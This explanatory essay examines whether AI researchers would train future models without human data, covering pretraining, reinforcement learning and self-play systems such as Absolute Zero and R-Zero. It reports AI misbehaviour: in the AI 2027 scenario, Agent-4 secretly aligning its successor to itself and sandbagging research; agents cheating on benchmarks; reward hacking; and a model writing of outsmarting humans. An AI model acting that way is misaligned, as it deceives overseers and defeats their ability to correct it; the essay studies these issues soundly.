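# Training AI without human data: whether superhuman AI researchers would do it, and what it would mean for alignment and interpretability

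## What it means to train a model without human data

Training without human data means training an AI model on material that no person wrote, drew or recorded. Today's large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn first from the human corpus, which is the text, code, images and recordings that people have made. Developers train them on other data only later. Decoupled training is training in which little or none of the data comes from the human corpus. The share of human data varies, and milder forms of decoupling are already routine.

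The stronger degrees matter because AI systems do a growing share of AI research. If that share keeps growing, it would eventually lead to a superhuman AI researcher, a system that does AI research, including choosing training data, better than the best human researchers. It might find the human corpus useful and keep it, or it might find something that trains its successors better. People can understand today's models as well as they do partly because the models learned from people, which is probably also part of the reason for whatever decent conduct the models have. For alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, a lot depends on how much of that understanding and decent conduct would remain if models stopped learning from people.

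### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers, the weights. At first the weights are random and the output is gibberish. Pretraining is the first and largest stage. Developers cut passages from the human corpus into tokens (words or pieces of words) and feed them to the network, which puts a probability on every possible next token. The training program then looks up which token really came next and shifts the weights slightly, so that this token would have received a higher probability. For a passage of tokens x₁ to x_T, the program drives down the sum

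L = −Σ log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}),

which is large whenever the model put a low probability on what the person in fact wrote. Agreement with the human record is the whole of the score at this stage.

A corpus of human text supplies nearly everything at once. Predicting the next word after "the capital of Peru is" requires a fact, and continuing a half-finished computer program requires a skill. Some grasp of jealousy helps predict the next line of a quarrel between two sisters, and a model can pick that up without anyone labelling the passage "jealousy". The model also absorbs a vast number of examples of conduct, such as people apologising, bargaining, lying and refusing to do things.

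After pretraining, a model continues the text it is given, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Developers therefore fine-tune it on a much smaller set of examples, typically requests paired with good answers, and often also on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. Human data at this stage mostly teaches the model how to behave, including what a helpful answer looks like and what to decline. Models now do part of the work of producing this training data. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022, people write the principles and a model evaluates answers against them.

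Reinforcement learning (RL) comes next. The model tries tasks, and the training program adjusts it towards whatever scored well. A verifier provides the score, and it can be anything that marks an answer without a person reading it, such as a program run, a proof checker or another model. Take a mathematics problem whose answer is 42. The model writes sixty-four solutions, the verifier passes those that end in 42, and training adjusts the weights to make solutions like these more likely. People may have supplied the problem and the answer, but the model produces the working, and nothing in this loop checks whether it resembles a person's. The Meta paper *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (Weston and Foerster, 2025) lists as an open issue that such training "can drift away from human reasoning without strong priors", where the priors are, in practice, the habits the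 model learned in pretraining.

### Degrees of decoupling

Synthetic data is training data generated by a model or a program rather than recorded from people or the world. Weston and Foerster describe creating it as a standard building block for frontier models. But the term covers kinds of data that have little in common, and it helps to sort them by how much human material they still contain.

1. A model rewrites human text. A developer takes a web page about tides, say, and has a model restate it as a textbook passage or as questions with answers. The wording is new, while the facts and most of the concepts still belong to whoever wrote the page.
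2. A model that learned from people writes new text. Self-Instruct, a method from 2022, starts from a small set of human-written tasks and has a language model write many more, with answers, for use in fine-tuning. No person wrote the new examples, yet everything in them passed through a model of human writing.
3. A model with ordinary pretraining sets its own tasks. In Absolute Zero, a system from 2025, a language model makes up coding problems and tries to solve them while a program checks the results. Its "zero data" refers to the tasks. The model had already learned language and programming from the human corpus.
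4. No human data enters at any stage. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, began with random weights and learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, with the rules and no human games.

Decoupled training removes human data, but not all human influence. Even AlphaZero depended on people, who invented chess and designed its network and search procedure. Moving from rewritten web pages to coding problems the model sets itself leaves pretraining in place, and a language model gets most of its concepts from pretraining. Removing all human data is a larger step because it removes that source of concepts, and no developer has publicly shown a general-purpose language model made this way. A model said to have "taught itself without human data" was usually pretrained on much of the internet first.

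A model can also take over more than its training data. In their survey of self-improvement, Weston and Foerster list five parts of a system that learning could change: the weights, the training data, the objective, the architecture and the overall code. In classic pretraining, only the weights change. A model that generates its own tasks also takes over the data, and a model that grades its own answers takes over the objective too. They reserve "recursive self-improvement" for a system that changes all five by designing successively more capable versions of itself, a vision they call "currently theoretical".

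Besides who wrote a training set, it matters what corrects its errors. People can correct them by reading and grading, programs can do so automatically, as when a compiler rejects faulty code, and measurements of the physical world can also serve as a check. Data that no person wrote may or may not have such a check. Twenty years of readings from an ocean buoy contain no human opinions about the sea, and a model that predicts them badly is wrong about the sea. Ten million unchecked stories written by a chatbot derive indirectly from human writing, and nothing corrects their errors. The type of check also matters, since a proof checker will catch every invalid step in a proof but cannot catch a false figure for the population of Lima.

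Some researchers want AI systems to learn more from measurements of the world, like the buoy's readings. Weston and Foerster quote an essay that calls for an "era of experience", in which AI systems would learn from the results of their actions, and would design and run their own experiments in fields such as materials science. That would tie the data firmly to reality. They also quote the essay's concession that this "provides fewer opportunities for humans to intervene and mediate the agent's actions". And training on buoy readings does nothing to keep a model's idea of a current close to an oceanographer's, so a model could be right about the sea and still be very hard for people to understand.

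### Concepts, interpretability and chain of thought

As a network processes text, each of its layers computes long lists of numbers, which make up its internal activity. A concept is a pattern in that activity that stands for something and affects what the model does. Suppose a pattern appears whenever the input is in French, and the model stops replying in French when researchers suppress it. That pattern is a concept of French. If suppressing it changed nothing, it would only be correlated with French text and wouldn't count as a concept.

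Interpretability is the study of what a model's internal activity represents and how it produces behaviour. A common method is to collect the inputs on which a pattern of activity is strongest and look for what they share, which works well when people already have a word for it. A model trained on human writing is likely to form concepts that people have words for. Whether a model trained without human data would also form them is an open question, and the answer affects how well this method would work on such a model.

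The chain of thought, the text a reasoning model writes for itself before it answers, is easier to inspect because anyone who knows the language can read it. It is readable because the model was pretrained on human text. A verifier that marks only the final answer does not directly reward the model for keeping it readable.

### How near a superhuman AI researcher is

No company claims to have a superhuman AI researcher. The closest claim is in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a post of 6 September which announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that does clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028.

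The measurements behind the claim come from OpenAI itself. By mid-August, its research organisation was running 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. An agent here is a model that works through a task with tools such as a code editor. This ratio measures the amount of work and is only weak evidence of what the work achieved. The rate of human intervention is more informative: over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention, although an automated classifier decided which tasks had succeeded. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and OpenAI said that people still set the research priorities. People would therefore be the ones to decide whether to stop using human data, though assembling a dataset is already closer to the agents' ordinary work.

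Anthropic, the developer of Claude, rates its own research on a scale from the research institute Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL4 the AI "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic put 26% of its AI research and development at that level in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. A Reuters report in The Business Times, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, gives the starting point as 1% in March. Anthropic placed none of the measured work at AL5. It based its ratings on Slack messages and other internal records. In *When AI Builds AI*, analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology complained that evidence in this area depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases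 of information from companies".

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the one outside check so far. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff. Its central estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at close to twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic's own benchmark index gave a speed-up of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the speed-up, and it tentatively attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI.

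The estimate is less certain than it appears. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when other laboratories' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders must take much of the assessment on trust. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said they worked up to twelve times faster with the newest internal model, but METR treated this as very weak evidence, according to Infobae. The same assessment found that people were doing the research with AI as an assistant, with only early signs of fully autonomous contributions. In a reply reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR's view was that AI cannot yet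 make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

However, agents already choose training data well within narrow limits. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 devise the method and the data for retraining small models, of roughly two to seven billion weights, to reduce faults such as deception and flattery. Each attempt had about thirty minutes on one processor and was scored on a fixed set of benchmarks. On all seven faults for which experienced human researchers had submitted ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human one. The comparison favored the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas and the winning method was the best of about 150, and Chen and colleagues decline to call it a direct one. People also built the benchmarks and wrote the rules, which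 barred the agents from training on text by the agents themselves or by any larger model. This task was much narrower than deciding what a frontier model should learn from.

The other half of the question is whether AI help with AI research is self-reinforcing. In the July 2026 system card released with Claude Opus 5, Anthropic judged the model "not close to substituting for our Research Scientists and Engineers" and below its threshold for a dramatic AI-driven acceleration. That judgement predates the newest internal models in METR's data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes a more general argument about when progress would speed up even if staff and computing power stayed fixed.

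In their model, A is algorithmic efficiency: if A doubles, the same capabilities take half the training compute. Ȧ is the rate at which A improves, and C is the capability of the models. An elasticity ε is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by one per cent. The speed-up sustains itself if

ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) · ε(C, A) > 1.

The first term represents how past discoveries make new ones easier or harder. The product represents the feedback loop in which better algorithms produce more capable AI models, which then find better algorithms. If the first term is 0.4 and the product is 0.3, both invented values, the total is 0.7, and growth slows unless someone keeps adding researchers or compute. Even with full automation, the total may not exceed one, because ideas may get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them.

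Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. They calculate that one extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%, and estimate the actual gain since the launch of coding agents at about 9%. This is compatible with METR's near-doubling, because a laboratory can work twice as fast with AI help and still need growing inputs to keep accelerating. But the 9% is a rough figure that relies on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, and they think it has been rising. In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists said they could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

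A shortage of good data is one bottleneck that could weaken the loop in their model. According to Infobae, METR saw no sign that data would hold Anthropic back over the next twelve months, but it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment and had little confidence in the conclusion.

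## Why AI researchers might leave human data behind, and why they might keep it

AI researchers, human or artificial, would stop using the human corpus only if they ran out of it or found something that trained better models. The case for expecting this rests on five premises, which no single author sets out in quite this form:

1. Imitating people teaches a model less and less as the model approaches the best human work.
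2. The stock of human text is finite, and the largest models will soon have used most of it.
3. Developers can turn computing power into new training data.
4. AI systems that do AI research will make the tasks and verifiers for this kind of training cheap to build.
5. Nothing in physics or in the theory of learning forbids training a capable model without human data.

The premises could support the weak conclusion that human data will shrink to a small share of what models learn from, or the strong conclusion that AI researchers will drop it altogether. The difference matters because a small share might still supply a model's language and many of its concepts. The strong conclusion also needs an additional premise, that keeping human data would make the next model worse or require more resources than the data is worth.

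### Who expects the change

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, the essay that Weston and Foerster quote, the RL pioneers Silver and Sutton (2025) predict that the data agents gather by acting will eventually "dwarf the scale of human data used in today's systems". This is the weak conclusion, and they allow that a small amount of human data, such as users' reports of their satisfaction, could steer a large amount of learning that otherwise uses none.

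Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, went further in 2024. He expected developers to train models on a carefully designed curriculum of synthetic data, so that the models would see real human data "rarely, if ever", except perhaps in a last stage that gets them used to the real world. But much of this synthetic data would come from earlier language models trained on human writing. Even if his forecast came true, most of each new model's concepts could still come indirectly from that writing.

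Silver has since founded a laboratory, Ineffable Intelligence, to act on the strong conclusion. He left Google DeepMind to do so, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*. Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by the investment firm Sequoia, summarize the plan as "No pre-training. No imitation." The British government's fund Sovereign AI (2026) has also invested. Some investors evidently take the idea seriously, though their funding does not show that it works.

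Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. He thinks people can do a kind of sustained figuring-out that language models never will, and he expects a later, more brain-like kind of AI to do it without first imitating people. In *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (Byrnes, 2026), he states the limit on language models as an opinion and doesn't defend it. On his view, human data would fall out of use because the whole technology had changed, so nobody would need to remove it from a language model's training.

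### The limits of imitation

If a textbook proof contains a wrong step, a model in pretraining scores better by predicting that step than by predicting the correct one. Imitation therefore pulls a model towards the level of its sources. Millidge adds that for a model near the human frontier, most of the corpus contains nothing new, and the few passages that could still improve it are hard to find.

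Silver and Sutton use history to illustrate the problem. A model trained only on human thought from a thousand years ago might explain a physical event in theistic terms, and one trained on thought from three hundred years ago might explain it in Newtonian terms. People had to make hypotheses and test them against the world to move beyond either view.

Human grading has a similar limit, because a model can't discover a strategy that its graders don't recognize as good. Silver and Sutton would replace the grader's advance judgement with "grounded" rewards, which measure what an action led to. For example, the trainer would have someone bake a cake and ask the people who eat it whether it's good, rather than asking an expert to judge the recipe. That reward doesn't depend on the expert's opinion, but it still comes from a person, so learning from experience can still involve human feedback.

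The premise is fairly convincing for any single skill. It is weaker for breadth, because a model trained on the writing of many chemists and lawyers already has broader knowledge than any one of them. Silver and Sutton also assert that progress from human data alone is "demonstrably slowing", but they give no measurement.

A ceiling on what human data can teach is a reason to add to that data, as DeepMind did with AlphaProof, its system for proving theorems. According to Silver and Sutton, AlphaProof was first trained on about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. Human proofs were about one in a thousand of the total, but DeepMind still used them. That count understates the human contribution, because DeepMind also built the system on a pretrained language model.

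### How much human text is left

The usual estimate of the stock of public human text is around 300 trillion tokens, from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Epoch AI. The figure accounts for text quality and for repeated training on the same text, and Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. If trends continued, language models would use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032. They would do so sooner if developers "overtrain", which means giving a model more data than is most efficient for its size, usually so that a small, cheap model performs well.

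The window has therefore opened, but the estimate is more than two years old and covers only public text, and METR saw no sign of a coming shortage at Anthropic. People also keep writing. A commenter on Byrnes's post suggests comparing human text to farmland, which yields a crop every year, instead of the usual fossil fuel. The commenter concedes that the text written each year is small compared with the accumulated stock, and that a growing share of it is model output.

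Running out of new human text gives nobody a reason to throw away the old. It does make the human share fall. If a developer uses H tokens of human text and S tokens of synthetic data, the human share is

H / (H + S).

If H is 300 trillion tokens, the human share falls to 10% when S reaches 2,700 trillion and to 1% when S reaches 29,700 trillion. The developer in this example still uses every human token. So the weak conclusion could come true just because S grows, without anyone deciding against human data. Villalobos and colleagues name synthetic data as one way to continue after the stock of human data is used up, along with learning from other kinds of data and getting more out of each token.

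### Turning computing power into data

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland et al., 2025), a detailed fictional scenario of the coming years, describes one method of using computation to produce training data, called iterated distillation and amplification. Trainers run a model, M₀, for longer, or run many copies of it at once, and keep only the best answers. This amplified system, Amp(M₀), gives better answers than M₀ does in a single quick attempt. They then train a new model, M₁, to produce those answers directly. M₁ is about as good in one attempt as Amp(M₀) was with extra computation, and the trainers can amplify M₁ in turn.

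The method depends on picking out the best answers. A test suite can do that for much of programming, and a proof checker can do it for formal mathematics. For tasks such as judging the quality of a report, Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that models will be good enough judges by 2027. Millidge expects this training to take models past human level wherever a task is easy to simulate, but expects much slower progress where success is hard to define or the result arrives long after the action. Silver and Sutton add that any fixed procedure for generating data will soon produce data that is too easy for an improving model, so the data has to get harder as the model gets better.

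Some facts can't be computed. A model can work out a new theorem by itself, but it can learn which medicines a hospital in Ghent keeps in stock only if someone records them.

AI researchers could probably create tasks and verifiers for software and mathematics with little effort. One commenter on Byrnes's post points out that writing a program to check the answer to a mathematics problem takes much less human effort than writing out the solution. In *AI 2027*, once the fictional company has automated its coding, it can rapidly produce environments (simulated settings with tasks and scores) to train its models' weaker skills.

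An environment for teaching a model to run a school would be harder to build, because it needs pupils, parents and teachers who behave realistically. The easiest way to simulate them convincingly is with language models trained on human text, so the new model would still learn indirectly from that text. Observing real pupils would avoid this, but it would be slow, and the records would be human data too.

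Nothing forbids a move away from human data, but that proves little. AlphaZero learned chess and Go without a single human game, and Byrnes points out that it overtook centuries of accumulated human knowledge in about 72 hours. But a program can simulate Go perfectly, and every game ends with a clear winner. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that RL systems of that period never made the jump from such closed problems to open-ended ones. They say human data gave AI its generality, and they expect experience to keep that generality while restoring the ability to discover new things. Nobody has yet shown publicly that experience alone can supply it.

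### How the fictional researchers of *AI 2027* train their successors

The scenario AI 2027, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes what AI researchers do with training data at each stage. Its company, OpenBrain, uses each model to help build the next. In January 2027 OpenBrain trains a model called Agent-2 on large amounts of synthetic data, filtered for quality, and on a growing range of RL tasks. It also buys new human data, paying people billions of dollars to record themselves working through long tasks. By March, copies of Agent-2 fill three data centres and produce training data around the clock, while two more data centres update the weights.

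The next model, Agent-3, automates coding. Agent-4 follows in September and is the first to do AI research better than any person. It begins as a copy of Agent-3, with the same pretraining setup, so even a superhuman AI researcher starts from human text in this forecast. Agent-4's advantage comes from new environments and more efficient learning algorithms used after pretraining.

A break from human data could come with Agent-5, which Agent-4 designs and which the scenario describes as "arguably a completely new paradigm, though neural networks will still be involved". That paradigm might or might not start from human text. Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and a good deal of trend extrapolation, but they say their uncertainty grows substantially for anything after 2026. Their scenario is a careful guess, and on data it is closer to the weak conclusion than to the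 strong one.

### What human text still provides

The human corpus already exists, and starting with it takes much less compute than starting with RL. In pretraining, the whole passage is known in advance, so the hardware can process many tokens at once, whereas in RL the model has to write its attempt one token at a time before the attempt can be scored.

The attempt also teaches the model much less per token. Suppose a verifier gives only a pass or a fail, and the model passes with probability p. The average information in the verdict is

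H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

In reinforcement learning (RL), a pass-or-fail result provides one bit of information if half the attempts pass, and about 0.011 bits if one in a thousand does, even though each attempt may be ten thousand tokens long. In pretraining, every token provides information about how to correct the model's prediction. Byrnes estimates that even if RL took half of all training compute, it might contribute only 0.01% of the information a model receives in training. He bases this on other people's rough calculations, so the figure is useful only as an indication of scale.

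He also compares the two stages by how far each raises the chance of success. The measure is

log₂(p after / p before).

In an invented example, pretraining raises a random network's chance of completing a task from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 0.1%, a gain of about 322 bits. RL then raises it from 0.1% to 90%, a gain of about 10 bits. The second gain makes a useless product useful, but RL would have had practically no hope of achieving it without pretraining, because RL learns from successful attempts and a random network would almost never produce one.

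Some experimental evidence supports this picture. Byrnes cites Yue and colleagues (2025), who found that a model without RL could generally solve the problems that the same model could solve with RL, if it had up to about a thousand tries. He warns that the work is out of date and used open models rather than the most advanced models and RL methods. But Liu and colleagues reported in *ProRL* (2025) that RL let a model solve tasks on which the original model failed no matter how often it tried.

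Byrnes doubts that this shows a wholly new ability. If a task needs twenty correct steps in a row and the original model gets each one right 10% of the time, its chance of finishing is 10⁻²⁰. If its success rate on each step rises to 95%, that chance becomes about 36%. The model would seem to have gained a new ability, although it could already do every step some of the time. He leaves open whether this happened.

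Readers of the post reasonably objected that bits don't measure importance. Knowing which pastry a particular bakery is famous for takes up bits, but a better habit of reasoning might take very few and matter far more. Another reader asked why companies would spend so much compute on RL if it taught so little. One answer in the discussion is that pretraining has diminishing returns. The part of a model's prediction error that training can still remove falls roughly in proportion to C^(−0.05), where C is compute, so ten times the compute removes only about 11% of it. RL can then be the better use of the next dollar even if pretraining supplied most of what the model can do. An AI researcher who reasoned this way would put a growing share of its new compute into RL and keep the pretraining.

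However, Byrnes's argument favours imitation in general, so efficiency is a reason to keep human data only while people are the best available source to imitate. He notes that companies already train models to imitate the reasoning of stronger ones whenever they can. This can't advance the frontier by itself, because someone has to build the stronger model first. But a superhuman AI researcher could use amplification to write a corpus better than its own everyday work, then train a successor to predict it. Every token of that corpus would carry information, as in human text, and it might contain fewer errors.

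The need to know about people would last longer. A model that drafts contracts has to know the law and what the parties are likely to fight over, which is contingent information. The health assistants and language tutors in Silver and Sutton's examples would also have to understand their users. A developer might supply this knowledge late in training and in small amounts, as Millidge suggests, and a model built only to prove theorems or run machine-learning experiments could manage with even less. The strong conclusion looks most plausible for such internal research models. For general-purpose systems, I think the premises support a shrinking share of human data, and they do little to explain why a developer would refuse cheap text that still helps.

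### What developers and agents do now

There is little evidence about current practice. Developers acknowledge using synthetic data but seldom say how much of their training data it makes up. Figures for the split between pretraining and RL can be misleading. Byrnes's post gives 20% as one guess at RL's share of training compute. He originally wrote over 50%, from a source he could no longer remember, and changed it after a commenter reported an AI system's guess, so neither figure is reliable.

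Spending is slightly better evidence. Byrnes cites a claim that each large AI company spends $10 to $15 billion a year on data. The figure seems to include both RL environments and material for imitation, and he couldn't separate the two. But he is confident that companies still pay for expert human work.

Chen and colleagues had AI agents propose training methods to fix faults such as deception and flattery, which gives some evidence of what AI researchers choose for themselves. Of the 1,601 methods proposed, 74% used text generated by the model being fixed. This may not reflect a preference for synthetic data, because the agents were barred from using the most obvious alternatives, text from themselves or any larger model. The agents also relied heavily on human research. For flattery, 98% of their methods followed one published technique, in which a model learns from its own non-flattering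 answers.

In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, but it could not change the training method. It tried more than fifty solutions in about sixty hours. The best used only about 2,400 examples, built from simple templates and public datasets, and closed 65% of the measured safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But the model it was correcting had already been through pretraining and some alignment training. None of these agents had to decide what a model should learn from at the start, which is the decision the forecast is about.

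### Following instructions or pursuing other ends

An AI researcher could move its successors away from human data even if its goals are ordinary. If people tell it to raise a score, and synthetic data raises the score, it will use synthetic data, as a human researcher would. The resulting model might be hard for people to understand, even though nobody intended that.

*AI 2027* also describes a more worrying case, in which Agent-4 has come to care about things its makers never asked for. It plans to align Agent-5 to itself while making Agent-5 appear to follow the company's rules. Agent-4 also deliberately underperforms on research that might expose it. The plan concerns whose aims Agent-5 will serve, but controlling the training data would be an obvious way to carry it out.

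Real behaviour can fall between the two. Chen and colleagues caught their agents cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, and in ten of those the agent had built training data to copy the benchmark's format. Those agents were trying to raise the score, as they had been told to, but they broke the rules to do it. They needn't have had a long-term plan to behave this way, but it means that an AI researcher's own description of its data may be unreliable.

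If an AI researcher wants to drop human data only to get a better score, people can change its instructions, for example by requiring it to keep human data in its successor's training unless dropping the data brings a large gain. They can also train two small models, one with human data and one without, and compare them. If the comparison shows no benefit and the AI researcher keeps pushing to drop human data, people have good reason to suspect another motive. If dropping the data both improves the successor and serves the researcher's own ends, people can't infer the motive from the comparison.

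## How a model learns from problems it sets itself

AlphaZero learned board games from the rules alone by combining self-play with search. For each position, its network outputs a probability for every legal move and an estimate of who will win. AlphaZero uses these to guide a search through many possible continuations, concentrating on the moves that turn out well. Because it looks ahead, the search usually picks better moves than the network would alone, so AlphaZero trains the network to match the search. If the network gives a knight move a probability of 10%, but 60% of the continuations searched begin with that move, training moves the probability towards 60%. Training also moves the estimate of the winner towards the game's actual result. The improved network then makes the next search stronger.

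Every game AlphaZero plays in training has a clear winner, and its opponent is about as strong as it is, so the games get harder as it improves. A language model practising programming has no rulebook and no opponent, so developers build substitutes. A proposer writes a task, a solver attempts it several times, and a verifier scores the attempts. Training then makes the solver's successful answers more likely, and makes the proposer more likely to write tasks of a useful difficulty. The proposer and solver are usually the same language model given different instructions, or two copies of it.

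### Absolute Zero

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) built this loop around short Python programs. Each task has a program, an input and the resulting output, one of which is hidden from the solver. For example, a program might double every number in a list and add up the results, so that the input [1, 2, 3] gives 12.

- In deduction, the solver sees the program and the input and has to predict 12.
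- In abduction, it sees the program and the output and has to find an input that fits. The verifier runs the program on whatever the solver suggests, so [6] is as good an answer as [1, 2, 3].
- In induction, it sees several inputs with their outputs and a short description, and has to write the program. The verifier tests the program on further pairs that the solver hasn't seen, so a program that only memorises the visible ones fails.

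The proposer is given six earlier tasks and an instruction to write something different. For deduction and abduction tasks, it writes a program and an input, and Python runs the program on that input to get the output, so the answer key is correct by construction. The system throws out programs that crash, import forbidden modules or give different results on two runs. Zhao and colleagues started with one trivial program that returns its input unchanged, and they say the model could have started without it.

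To judge difficulty, the solver tries each new task eight times. If r̄ is the share of attempts that succeed, the proposer's reward is

r = 0 if r̄ = 0 or r̄ = 1, and r = 1 − r̄ otherwise.

A task that the solver always or never solves earns nothing. One success in eight earns 0.875, four earn 0.5 and seven earn 0.125. Zhao and colleagues describe this as favouring moderate difficulty, but the formula pays most for tasks that the solver barely manages. Chance softens that. If the solver's true success rate is p, it fails all eight attempts with probability (1 − p)⁸, and the proposer's expected reward is

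(1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸.

The average reward is highest for tasks the solver gets right about a quarter of the time (p ≈ 0.26).

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on versions of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba with about seven billion weights. They used three coding benchmarks and six in mathematics. For the version specialised in code, the combined average rose from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model in their table, which had trained on 57,000 human-curated problems, scored 48.6. The code version's mathematics average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although its training consisted entirely of puzzles about programs.

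That comparison favours Absolute Zero, because the rival started from the general version of Qwen2.5-7B rather than the code version. From the same general version, Absolute Zero reached 46.8, slightly less than the rival. Several models that had practised on human-made mathematics problems also scored higher than Absolute Zero on mathematics alone, with the best reaching 45.8. Still, Absolute Zero got most of the benefit of training on tens of thousands of human problems without using any. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver and not the proposer, the average fell by just 1.4 points.

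"Zero data" here means that no data was added after the model was pretrained on human text. People also wrote the proposer's instructions, which suggest standard programming ideas such as trees and dynamic programming. The same is true of the other language-model systems in this line of work, and the phrase is even looser for some of them. The model in *Dr. Zero* (2026) writes its own questions but relies on a search tool to answer them, and search tools mostly return text that people wrote.

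Zhao and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta. At step 132, the model wrote in its chain of thought that it should design a "ludicrous and convoluted" function to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". This worried the researchers, who call it the "uh-oh moment" and report several such passages.

The passage is less sinister in context. The model was acting as proposer, with instructions to write a hard puzzle for a "test subject", and was rewarded for puzzles that the solver usually failed. The language could easily have come from pretraining. But the verifier only runs the code, so it would have given the puzzle the same score whatever reasoning the model wrote. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the method still needs human oversight, but did not work out how to provide it.

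### Scoring answers that no program can check

Python can check what a program does, but most questions can't be checked this way. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) instead has the solver answer each question several times and counts the most common answer as correct. The proposer gets a higher reward for questions the solver is uncertain about. *R-Zero* reports gains of 6.49 points in mathematics and 7.54 in general reasoning for a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with four billion weights.

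Agreement between attempts is good evidence that an answer is right when mistakes are scattered, but attempts by one model often share the same mistake. Suppose a question has two plausible answers and the solver picks the right one 40% of the time. A majority of nine independent attempts is right only about 27% of the time, and a majority of 99 only about 2%. Adding more attempts to the vote makes the answer key less accurate, and when the majority is wrong, training penalises the correct attempts.

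Other substitutes have the same weakness. *Group-Marginalized Self-Rewarding RL Drives Zero-Label Self-Evolving* (2026) lists rewards based on the model's confidence, how concentrated its probabilities are, and several forms of voting. Each can reward a wrong answer that the model gives confidently or consistently.

*G-Zero* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with the same first author, tested R-Zero, with mixed results. Training with R-Zero raised an eight-billion-weight Qwen3 model's score on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, from 7.19% to 13.34%. But the model got worse at following instructions and at conversation, and its average over seven measures fell from 33.95% to 32.59%. Llama-3.1-8B got worse on every measure, including mathematics. The test doesn't show how much of these declines came from wrong majority answers.

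Another option is a reward model, a network that predicts how good people would find an answer. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) used one to train a small Llama model that could already follow instructions. The solver's reward was the reward model's score, and the proposer's was the negative of the solver's average score. Another AI model compared the trained model with the original on a set of everyday requests. The trained model won 40.1% of the comparisons, against 40.9% for ordinary RL on an existing set of requests. Ties count separately, so a model matched against itself would win a third of the time, which makes both results modest improvements. The self-play used no new requests from people, but human preferences could still shape it through the reward model.

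A solver can also exploit a flaw in its reward model, which is called reward hacking. With a different reward model, Kuba and colleagues found that the solver answered most requests in Python, even when code clearly didn't help. They added a second score, for which the original model rated each exchange on seven criteria, such as whether the request was clear and the answer useful. With this score, the win rate was 40.6%, and they say training could continue more or less indefinitely.

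The proposer's incentives were a problem too, because impossible requests lower the solver's score just as hard ones do. After 1,000 rounds, one of its requests was for instructions to build a submarine that could dive to 100 metres on a 12-litre scuba tank. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and Yang, 2026) trains the judge alongside the proposer and solver. That could keep the judge from falling behind the solver, but the judge still needs some source of good judgement.

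G-Zero does without a judge. The proposer writes a question q and a short hint h, and the solver first answers without the hint. The system then calculates how much less likely the solver would have been to give that answer if it had seen the hint. For an answer with tokens a₁ to a_T, the measure is

δ = (1/T) Σ [log π(a_t | q, a₁, …, a_{t−1}) − log π(a_t | q, h, a₁, …, a_{t−1})],

where π is the probability that the solver gives a token. If the hint halves the probability of every token, δ is log 2, or about 0.69. The proposer earns more for a larger δ, which should lead it to questions where the solver lacks something that a hint can supply. The solver also writes an answer with the hint, and training makes it prefer this answer to its unaided one.

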